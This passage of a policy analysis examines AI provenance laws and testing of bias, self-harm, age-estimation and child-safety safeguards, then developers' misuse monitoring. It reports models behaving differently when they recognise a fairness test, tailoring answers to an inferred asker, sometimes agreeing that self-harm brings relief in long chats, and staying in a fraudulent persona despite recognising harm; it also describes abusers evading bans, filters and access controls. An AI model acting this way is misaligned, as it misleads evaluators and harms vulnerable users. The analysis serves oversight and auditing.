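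| European Union | Must add machine-readable marks to images, audio, video and text | Must reduce serious risks; the law lists deepfake labels as one possible measure | Marks: 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| China | Must add hidden marks, and visible labels where content could mislead people | Must check for marks and label AI content | 1 September 2025 |
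| California | Must add hidden marks to images, audio and video, and offer a free tool that reads them | Must detect origin records and show them to users | Generators: 2 August 2026, with new rules from 30 September; platforms: 1 January 2027 |

The European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them visibly, but exempts those acting in a purely personal capacity, including many social media users. Fines for failing to mark content can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

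A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, explains how to comply. The law firm Slaughter and May says the code separates mandatory, recommended and optional measures. SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* reported that the code's second draft combined secured metadata with a watermark. Using both makes sense because a screenshot removes the metadata but often leaves the watermark, while the metadata holds details that a watermark can't.

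China's Cyberspace Administration has the most detailed rules for platforms. A platform that finds a hidden mark must label the post as AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user declares the content as AI-made, it must label the post as possibly AI-generated. If the platform itself detects signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI-generated content. Viewers can then tell how strong the evidence is. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging marks.

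California rewrote its AI transparency law eight weeks after it took effect. The original covered only generators with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer a visible label. The new version, SB 1000, drops both the user threshold and the visible-label requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The hidden mark has to identify the company, the system and the time of creation.

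SB 1000 also requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Given the laboratory results, that qualification will matter a great deal in any lawsuit, because a company could argue that no better watermark exists and the state would need its own tests to answer. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is small for a large AI company.

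Watermarks are hardest to enforce on open-weight models, because whoever runs one can leave the watermark out. From January 2027, sites that offer generators to Californians may not knowingly provide ones that lack the hidden mark. If a company learns that a business with a licence has disabled the mark, it must end the licence or send a formal notice within 72 hours. But the company has no duty to look for such changes, and it will probably never learn of a user who removes the mark at home.

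### Testing compliance from outside

An official can start by generating the files, so that their origin is certain. The sample should cover each app, the interface for programmers and every type of content, because a company may mark pictures from its website but not those from a business customer's product. Free tools will show whether the files have signed records. The official can then post the files on each platform from several accounts and devices, wait a day, look for labels and download the files again. Indicator found that the upload device affected the result. Europe's public database of moderation decisions can't replace this test, because users can't pick out labelling decisions by the four platforms in the September study.

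Watermarks are harder for outsiders to check because the company usually holds the key. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies and found none for seven. Only one of the detectors they found recognised all the images from its own company's generator. An official can run the same kind of test by mixing marked files with edited copies, staff photographs and other companies' output, and submitting them without saying which is which.

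The number of files limits what such a test can show. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 human-made files, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. Confirming a claimed rate of one in 90,000 would take about 270,000 files. A numerical score for each file would be more useful than a yes or no, because it would show the official how close human work comes to the detector's threshold.

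The company could also adjust a detector during an announced inspection, for example by lowering its threshold so that it catches more. Resubmitting the same files from ordinary accounts some months later would reveal a change. SB 1000 lets companies set reasonable limits on access to their verification tools to prevent misuse. Such limits are useful because someone trying to remove a watermark can use the detector to check whether they have succeeded. But a query limit could also make a proper audit impossible, so regulators may need an exemption.

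An official can sometimes test for a text watermark without the company's detector. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a statistical test that sends a model many prompts and looks for the bias that a green list creates. The test found the watermark in three open models, even when the software switched at random between three keys. But the test has to suit the type of watermark, so a negative result may only mean that the company uses another type. The test can show that a watermark exists, but it doesn't measure how well the company's detector finds that watermark in edited text.

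A regulator could run the detector on its own computers, so that the company would not learn which files are under investigation and could not treat the regulator's queries differently from anyone else's. However, a leaked key would make the watermark easy to forge. SB 1000 offers another option by allowing companies to rely on a third party's verification tool. An independent laboratory could run one tool for several companies, test it on every new version of their generators and publish the error rates.

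## Tests of protections against bias, self-harm and harm to minors

Someone testing a watermark detector knows which files came from an AI, and so can mark each result right or wrong. Testers have no such answer key for a chatbot's reply to someone who feels suicidal, or for its account of a political dispute. These harms also usually occur without anyone attacking the product. An employer who uses a model to sort job applications wants good candidates, and a teenager who talks to a chatbot at night may only want company. Counting jailbreaks would miss such harms, so testers compare the answers that different people get, or ask clinicians to judge them. With sexual images of children, people do attack the product and the model should clearly refuse, but the law forbids most testers from trying the attack.

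### Bias for or against groups of people

The usual test for bias is to give a model two prompts that differ in one detail, such as an applicant's name, and compare the answers. Economists developed this method by sending made-up résumés to employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 models. They wrote four pairs of applications for each of about 6,000 real American job advertisements. The two applicants in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to decide whether to offer a phone interview.

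GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose the applicant with the white name 953 times and the one with the Black name 443 times. If names made no difference, each count would typically fall within about 19 of 698. The gap of 510, out of 24,024 pairs in total, is 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points economists had measured among large American employers.

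Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' safety training overcorrected the earlier bias, but they did not test that explanation. Their only evidence about older models comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and hospital triage. The models rated applicants one at a time, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at once. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, of which about two would look significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, none was significant. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, too small a difference to distinguish from chance after the correction.

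A test may find no bias because it isn't sensitive enough to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran checked the sensitivity of theirs by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured an added gap of 0.5 places as 0.48, but could not reliably tell a gap of 0.1 from none. An average over five models can also hide a gap in one of them. Both studies included Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about one point in the larger test by Gao and colleagues.

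Models can often tell when someone is testing them for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model the same application under four names, it ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards what such requests were for, the models usually described a test of fairness. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may just reflect the identical content. Such a test reveals little about how models treat real applicants, who are never identical. The researchers got usable rankings only by mixing applications of different quality and balancing the names across many lists. In those lists, being listed first moved an applicant up 0.11 places, an effect comparable to the largest demographic one.

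They also nearly raised a false alarm. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups had been assigned different applications. When both groups had the same applications, the difference was 0.01. An auditor should therefore ask to see the applications as well as the average scores.

Some developers test for bias with questions that are easy to recognise as tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on a public set of questions called BBQ. In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model has to say which of them was forgetful. The text doesn't give the answer, and Mythos 5.1 recognised this in 100% of such questions. When the text did include the missing fact, the model's accuracy was 89.9%, and if the true answer matched a stereotype,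 the model was slightly more likely to say it couldn't tell. The perfect score is weak evidence that the model would be unbiased in hiring, because a model can learn to recognise this style of question.

### Political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with pairs of prompts that take opposite political sides, such as the Democratic and Republican positions on healthcare. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally detailed, helpful and well supported. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly American. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

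Anthropic's own models did not rank first in its test, which it published so that others could rerun it. But Claude had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Later Claude models may depend less on such instructions, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without any.

As graders, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of answers, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement shows consistency rather than accuracy. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether dodging a request counts as bias.

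The results of a political bias test also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models three standard political questionnaires and changed only what the asker said about themselves. Across 30,990 responses, the models partly adapted their answers to the asker's apparent identity. A regulator who asks each question once, without saying who is asking, will therefore measure both the model's political leanings and its adjustment to the asker it infers.

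Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its score rewards models for giving equally strong evidence for both sides, which suits disputes about values but not disputes where the facts favour one side. A model that argued equally well that vaccines do and do not cause autism would be scored as even-handed, although the claim that they cause autism is false.

The US government has begun to use its contracts to define bias in language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the president's budget office, requires federal agencies to write two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", into contracts for language models. The Department of Energy (2026) has since told its contracting staff how to do this. Agencies must ask for at least a usage policy, a summary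 of the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. The memorandum sets no pass mark, so in practice each agency's officials decide what counts as neutral, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

Discrimination law gives judges a firmer standard for hiring. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed that Workday's screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. A test of the underlying model would not settle such a case, because the employer's instructions and the way the software presents applicants can change the screening results. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

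### Users in distress

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to notice signs of distress, including indirect ones, and to respond calmly without confirming a delusion. The model also refers people to crisis helplines, doctors and friends. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced another measure, routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Routing lets a company use a slower and more careful model only for the conversations that need it, but the system must first detect the distress.

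Signs of a mental health crisis are difficult to detect because they are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. On a service with 100 million weekly users, that would be 150,000 and 70,000 people. When signs are this rare, a detector will also flag many users who are fine. This matters little if those users only get a gentler answer and a helpline number.

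OpenAI updated ChatGPT's main model on 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), after working with more than 170 clinicians. It measured the change in three ways:

| Subject | Fall in poor answers, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated tests, before and after | Estimated fall in poor answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
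| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% → 97% | 80% |

OpenAI's headline claim of a 65% to 80% fall comes from the last column, which is the company's own estimate against its own written standard. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers to deliberately difficult conversations and found a smaller improvement. That difference doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated, because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. None of the falls shows how many poor answers remain in real use. The announcement gives no starting rate, and a fall of 65% could take the rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

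The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. Two people labelling at random would agree 50% of the time if each called half of the answers acceptable, and 68% of the time if each called four-fifths acceptable (0.8² + 0.2²). The clinicians' agreement could therefore be moderate or barely better than chance. An auditor would need the full table of ratings to tell, and should also ask whether the clinicians knew which model wrote each answer.

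### Long conversations

A model that answers single messages well may still behave badly over a whole conversation, so Anthropic tests its models with simulated users. Its experts describe a person, including what the person wants and how they try to get it, and an older Claude model plays that person. The tested model passes only if it behaves well throughout the conversation. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded acceptably to 99.3% of single messages but in only 60% (±14 points) of the simulated conversations.

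Part of the drop is expected because a conversation contains more replies that could fail. If a conversation had 20 replies, each with an independent 99.3% chance of being acceptable, about 87% of conversations (0.993^20) would contain no bad reply. The actual figure was well below that. The simulated users may be harder to deal with than the single messages, but Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier or helped before establishing what the user intended. In conversations about self-harm, the model sometimes agreed that self-harm could bring relief, while still discouraging it and pointing the person towards help.

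Models also tend to adapt to the person they are talking to, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with political questions. A long conversation gives a model more to adapt to, so it may gradually come to agree with someone who spends hours describing their despair. That would help explain why safeguards weaken during long conversations even when nobody is trying to break them.

Standing instructions made a large difference. Fable 5.1 behaved well in 94% of the simulated conversations in Anthropic's own chat app, where the model receives them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its previous model, Fable 5, handled discussions of suicide and self-harm worse in some respects, and that updating the app's instructions largely fixed the problem. A business that builds a companion chatbot on the same model without such instructions may get a result closer to 60%.

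A warning sign may also appear in an earlier conversation. Someone might describe a crisis on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question about medicines on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when a serious concern arises, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for threats to other people.

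The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could make the chatbot treat someone as suicidal in later conversations, and the person might not know why. OpenAI should therefore report how often the notes are seriously wrong, as well as the average score.

OpenAI also says that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. In October 2025 it had already reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, and a rate that high can't rise by half. The later test was probably harder, or the 50% may refer to a drop in failures.

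Independent testers can also use simulated users, preferably based on descriptions written by clinicians who don't work for the developer. They should run the conversations through the ordinary app, because tests through the API may leave out standing instructions, routing and notes from earlier chats. Tests with simulated users can't show whether real people would call a helpline or feel better afterwards.

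### Estimating age and involving parents

Anthropic limits its consumer app to adults, while OpenAI admits teenagers to ChatGPT and gives them a more restricted version. OpenAI decides who gets that version using a model that estimates age from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, what times of day it is active and how its use changes. This catches some children who lie about their age, but it may not distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, since both may use a chatbot in much the same way.

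OpenAI's system for telling minors from adults can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. In an article on a Wall Street Journal report, The Decoder said the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week would get the adult version. OpenAI had planned to let adults generate erotic content. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and the company later postponed the feature indefinitely.

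Suppose the service also had 700 million adult users and misjudged 2% of them. The teen version would then contain 88 million minors and 14 million adults, so most of its accounts would belong to minors. A filter for rare crimes, by contrast, raises mostly false alarms. Restricting every doubtful account would put more minors in the teen version, but also millions more adults.

An adult placed in the teen version of ChatGPT can appeal by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a separate verification company. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the image within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults resent having to give more personal details to correct the software's mistake. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the software's estimate can change,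 so an adult who has had full access for months may need to appeal. Users who object to having their habits analysed can stop it by verifying their age, but they must then send Persona a selfie or an identity document.

Appeals also reveal mostly one kind of error, because adults misjudged as minors have a reason to complain, while a 15-year-old with the adult version does not. A low number of successful appeals is therefore not evidence that the system misses few minors. To measure that, a tester needs accounts whose owners' ages are already known, for example from families who agree to take part. The tester should break down the results by age, because missing a 13-year-old is worse than missing someone a week short of 18.

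Parental controls, which OpenAI promised in September 2025, let a parent link an account to a teenager's and restrict what the teenager's account can do. They work only if a parent is involved and the teenager keeps using the linked account. A tester can set up linked accounts, try each restriction on a phone and a computer, and then open a second account as the teenager to see whether the protections still apply, which a company's count of linked accounts would not show.

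### Sexual images of children

Developers can recognise known abuse images without looking at them. Hotlines such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States collect reports from the public and companies. They share hashes of the reported images, and software checks each file's hash against the list. Many of these hashes, unlike those in provenance records, stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Matching makes few mistakes, but it can't recognise an image that nobody has reported, including every newly generated one.

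Developers use classifiers to detect new abuse images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that an accurate classifier needs to learn from real examples, which most organisations may not legally possess. Researchers have found abuse images in datasets used to train popular models. Developers therefore also use hashes and classifiers to remove such material from training data, and avoid websites known to host it.

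Removing every illegal picture from the training data would not be enough to stop an image generator from producing new ones, because it can combine things it learned separately, such as adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless stand-ins. They trained a model on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but none showing both, and it could still draw blond people in glasses. They cite another experiment in which models drew children in glasses even after researchers had removed 94% of the pictures of children. In a collection with a million pictures of children, 60,000 would remain. Some developers therefore try to remove adult sexual material as well.

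Checking whether any of this works is harder than for other safeguards, because American law limits who may handle or make the images:

| Who | May possess the images | May use the hashes | May train software on the images | May generate images to test a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Only in special cases | Yes | Only in special cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
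| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A red team that tried to make an image generator produce child sexual abuse images would be committing a crime, even if it wanted only to report the weakness. Developers therefore test with stand-ins or skip the test. The police may test directly, but Kale and colleagues doubt that they always have the money or expertise. No public benchmark exists, so a company's statement that its generator "cannot" produce such images rests on indirect evidence. An auditor can check that hash matching ran on all the training data and that the output classifier is on. An auditor can also test whether the generator will produce adult nudity, since a model that can't produce nudity at all is less likely to produce nude images of children.

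Chatbots that write only text are easier to test. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 behaved acceptably in 84% of simulated conversations about child safety without standing instructions, and in 100% in Anthropic's own app. A separate test used requests to build software for making or spreading sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. A few answers gave some technical help, but Anthropic's other safeguards made such answers less frequent.

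Kale and colleagues argue that child safety needs new techniques, not just stricter use of existing ones, because existing techniques assume testers can see the data and try the attack. Their argument applies to hosted products such as Grok as well as to open-weight models.

Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions test models under secure conditions. The UK government took up this idea in November 2025, when it proposed amending its Crime and Policing Bill so that ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to test whether models can generate abuse images. Authorised testers could measure a failure rate directly, as red teams do for other safeguards. Someone might still have to look at the abuse images a test produces, and people who do such work risk lasting trauma, so Kale and colleagues also call for methods that assess a model before it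 has finished generating an image.

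## What developers report from monitoring real use

Tests before release mostly rely on invented users. After release, a developer can watch what real customers do and close the accounts of those who break its rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on people they have caught, and these reports are some of the best public evidence of how criminals and governments misuse AI. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and can only report misuse that someone noticed.

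### From a flag to a ban

The classifiers that filter conversations also provide the first signals for monitoring. A single flag means little, so Anthropic also looks for patterns across an account. In a method called hierarchical summarisation, software condenses each interaction into a short summary and then analyses the summaries together. A request for one angry comment about electricity prices looks ordinary, but if the same account asks for 300 comments, each in the voice of a different American, the summaries will suggest a propaganda operation.

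Organised abusers often spread their work over many accounts. Investigators link these accounts through shared payment methods, related internet addresses and simultaneous bursts of activity. They also follow up tips from other companies and watch hacker forums. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators then try to identify who is behind the activity, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. For example, after other companies harvested Claude's written reasoning to train their own models, Anthropic made Claude summarise its reasoning before responding.

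### Keeping customers' data

Investigators can only connect conversations that the company has kept. Some business customers use zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy of what they send. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on these models and future ones of similar ability, including traffic that arrives through other companies' services. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

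A hospital or law firm has good reason to object that its confidential papers now sit on someone else's computers for a month, where a hacker could steal them or a court could demand them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how much investigators can read. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, was secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude. The requests included camera records of one person's movements and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model and had no way of knowing that Anthropic could see their data.

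The same report also contains the best argument for retention. A platform that gave virus researchers access to Claude used a zero-retention service to hide the researchers' questions. A 30-day limit is a compromise between the two concerns. It lets investigators connect several weeks of requests, but if they became suspicious at the end of a six-month project, they would normally find only the last month of requests.

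### Cases from the threat reports

Anthropic's report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose activity matches public accounts of Midnight Blizzard, hackers widely linked to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude at every stage of its work. Before Anthropic disrupted the operation, the group had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and taken more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic says it shares intelligence from such cases with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It does not explain how it first detected the group or how long the group had been using Claude, so readers can't tell whether monitoring stopped the operation early or late.

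In the report's fraud case, a Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real, though about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Anthropic found that Claude ran more than 4,700 of these personas over two weeks in April 2026, and that they sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to Apple, Google and the other AI developers whose models the studio had used.

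A filter that checks one conversation at a time had little chance of catching this fraud. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed that customers were paying to talk to people who did not exist. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the text a model receives often lacks the evidence of misuse. It also supports the reply that account records can supply some of that evidence, since most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks that Anthropic often detects through its general checks for account abuse. However, safeguards also failed in some cases where the evidence was available to the model. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some with seriously ill or distressed users, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude still stayed in character.

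OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar scam, in which a network in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned the network's accounts.

Developers can roughly measure a propaganda operation's reach from its public posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One wrote comments blaming data centres for high electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Investigators learned the first group's aims from work reports that its members had uploaded to ChatGPT. OpenAI banned both groups. Most of the posts it found had attracted little or no response, so it gave the activity the lowest rating on a scale of how widely such campaigns spread.

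Outsiders can partly check that judgement because the posts were on X. But OpenAI had an interest in this case, since it builds data centres itself and thinks accounts connected to the second group spread false claims of a ChatGPT data leak. OpenAI might not have published a separate report on a campaign against another industry.

Google's threat reports draw on a wider range of evidence. In May 2026 Google announced that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed had been built with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks that finding the exploit early may have prevented this. The full report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), combines evidence from Gemini with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins at other organisations. The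 discovery is therefore better evidence of Google's security research than of how well it monitors Gemini. Google's measures against misuse of Gemini include classifiers and disabling malicious accounts.

Bans often fail to keep people out. Anthropic found the virus research platform through a grant application for work at a military institute on making a virus more harmful. The biology filter had blocked every exchange about the application, but reviewers investigated further because the subject and the institute worried them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days. The operator also arranged for other, more permissive models to answer the biology questions. The research continued, and Claude still helped edit documents about its results.

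### Trusted access

Filters usually can't distinguish a security professional's request from a criminal's, so developers increasingly check who their customers are and loosen the filters for those they trust.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for code that demonstrates a published software flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses. The version for verified defenders writes the code for use in a test environment but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group after stricter checks, will write the code and run it against a live system. OpenAI trained this model mainly to refuse less and does not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Protection at the top level therefore depends heavily on choosing the right customers and monitoring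 what they do.

Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, only to members of Project Glasswing in April 2026. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026). CyberScoop reported in June that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in 15 countries to the original 50 or so, and that the model had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Members later moved to Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity filters. Security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access since October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

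Starting with large technology companies made some sense, because fixing a flaw in a common operating system protects everyone who installs the update. But it does much less for a hospital with two IT staff and an old program that nobody else uses. Public bodies had to wait too. *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (The News International, 2026) reported only in September, five months after Glasswing began, that the European Commission had confirmed the agency's access. Governments can also decide who gets access, so a defender in another country could lose it through a decision in Washington. In June, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US commerce secretary had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted defenders, while Fable 5 remained under a government restriction.

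Anthropic has tried to reach some of those left out. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in the company's Claude Security product. It also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. These measures help, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may still lack the staff to fix all the flaws the model finds.

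Every extra member also gives thieves another login to steal. Suppose 200 organisations each have 20 people with access, and each login has a 0.1% chance of theft in a year. The expected number of thefts is 4,000 × 0.001 = 4, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^4,000, or about 98%, so a company running such a programme should plan for stolen accounts. A thief gets the looser filters and may also benefit from the account's good record, because requests that would look suspicious from a new customer are normal for a security team.

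A small group that included a worker for one of Anthropic's contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. More than two weeks later, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems. The group's continued access suggests that monitoring either missed it or did not lead to action quickly enough, even though the model had few authorised users.

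Since June, OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins. Organisations may instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing. This makes passwords harder to steal but would not stop an insider from misusing a genuine login. Developers can limit the damage by restricting each account to approved systems and checking it again when its behaviour changes. An auditor could ask how many accounts the company has suspended for suspected theft and how long each suspected thief had access.

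### Copying a model by questioning it

Companies also monitor for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor distils them without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy programmer might reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account, and a typical request, such as one for careful data analysis, also looked harmless. Anthropic noticed that hundreds of accounts were sending variations of the same request, aimed at the same narrow skill, and that some shared payment methods and timing. It traced the accounts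 to the companies through internet addresses and other technical records, in some cases with confirmation from industry partners.

Bans at best slowed these campaigns. In its September report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts so it can act against all of them together. It can also require suspicious accounts to prove their identity and ban those that do not.

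Anthropic treats distillation as a safety issue because a copied model gains the skills of the original without its safeguards. If the copier publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic also says its own experiments show that distillation can help a model develop dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. An independent laboratory could test this by training a model on harmless answers and measuring its dangerous skills before and after.

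The commercial interest is just as clear, since distillation lets a competitor skip much of the cost of research. Anthropic also uses these cases to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. TechInformed noted that none of the three companies named in February had publicly responded when it published its article. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Google (2026) describes similar attempts on its models as "a type of corporate espionage" by private companies around the world. The evidence of who copied what is mostly in developers' private records, so a regulator can take the safety argument seriously without accepting a developer's account of the copying.

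### The missing denominator

Companies publish counts of the misuse they caught, but outsiders can't judge how well monitoring works without knowing how much misuse there was. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Those accounts would be about 83% of the total if 1,000 accounts had been misusing Claude in this way, but less than 1% if 100,000 had.

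Even the number of abusers caught is unclear. The 832 accounts include only those with enough detail for a thorough analysis, so they probably overrepresent long or elaborate operations. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people, since just three companies had 24,000 accounts. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or one abuser who keeps opening new accounts.

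Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish, and that they are not typical. Readers can learn from them what abusers can do, but not how common fraud is compared with espionage.

Only one misuse case in the September report, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic attributes the absence of malicious cyber activity involving these models to their safeguards. That may be right, but there was also less opportunity for misuse, because Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers and few customers had Mythos. People who misused the newer models may also have been better at avoiding detection.

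There is more direct evidence that strong filters drive some people to other models. Staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that abusers may use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI noted that one Chinese influence programme favours open-weight models that it runs itself. A fall in misuse at one company could therefore leave total misuse unchanged.

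A few additional figures would tell outsiders much more:

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Share of harmful conversations in a large random sample, labelled by people | How much misuse there is to catch |
| Share of abusers identified by outsiders whom the company had already found | The catch rate for misuse that is visible from outside |
| Time from an account's first harmful request to its ban | How much an abuser can do before detection |
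| Share of banned users who return, and how soon | Whether bans stop people or only delay them |
| Share of bans that the company reverses | Roughly how often it bans honest customers |

The few detection times Anthropic has published are worryingly long. Criminals used one stolen customer key for about three weeks, and a political hacker ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys.

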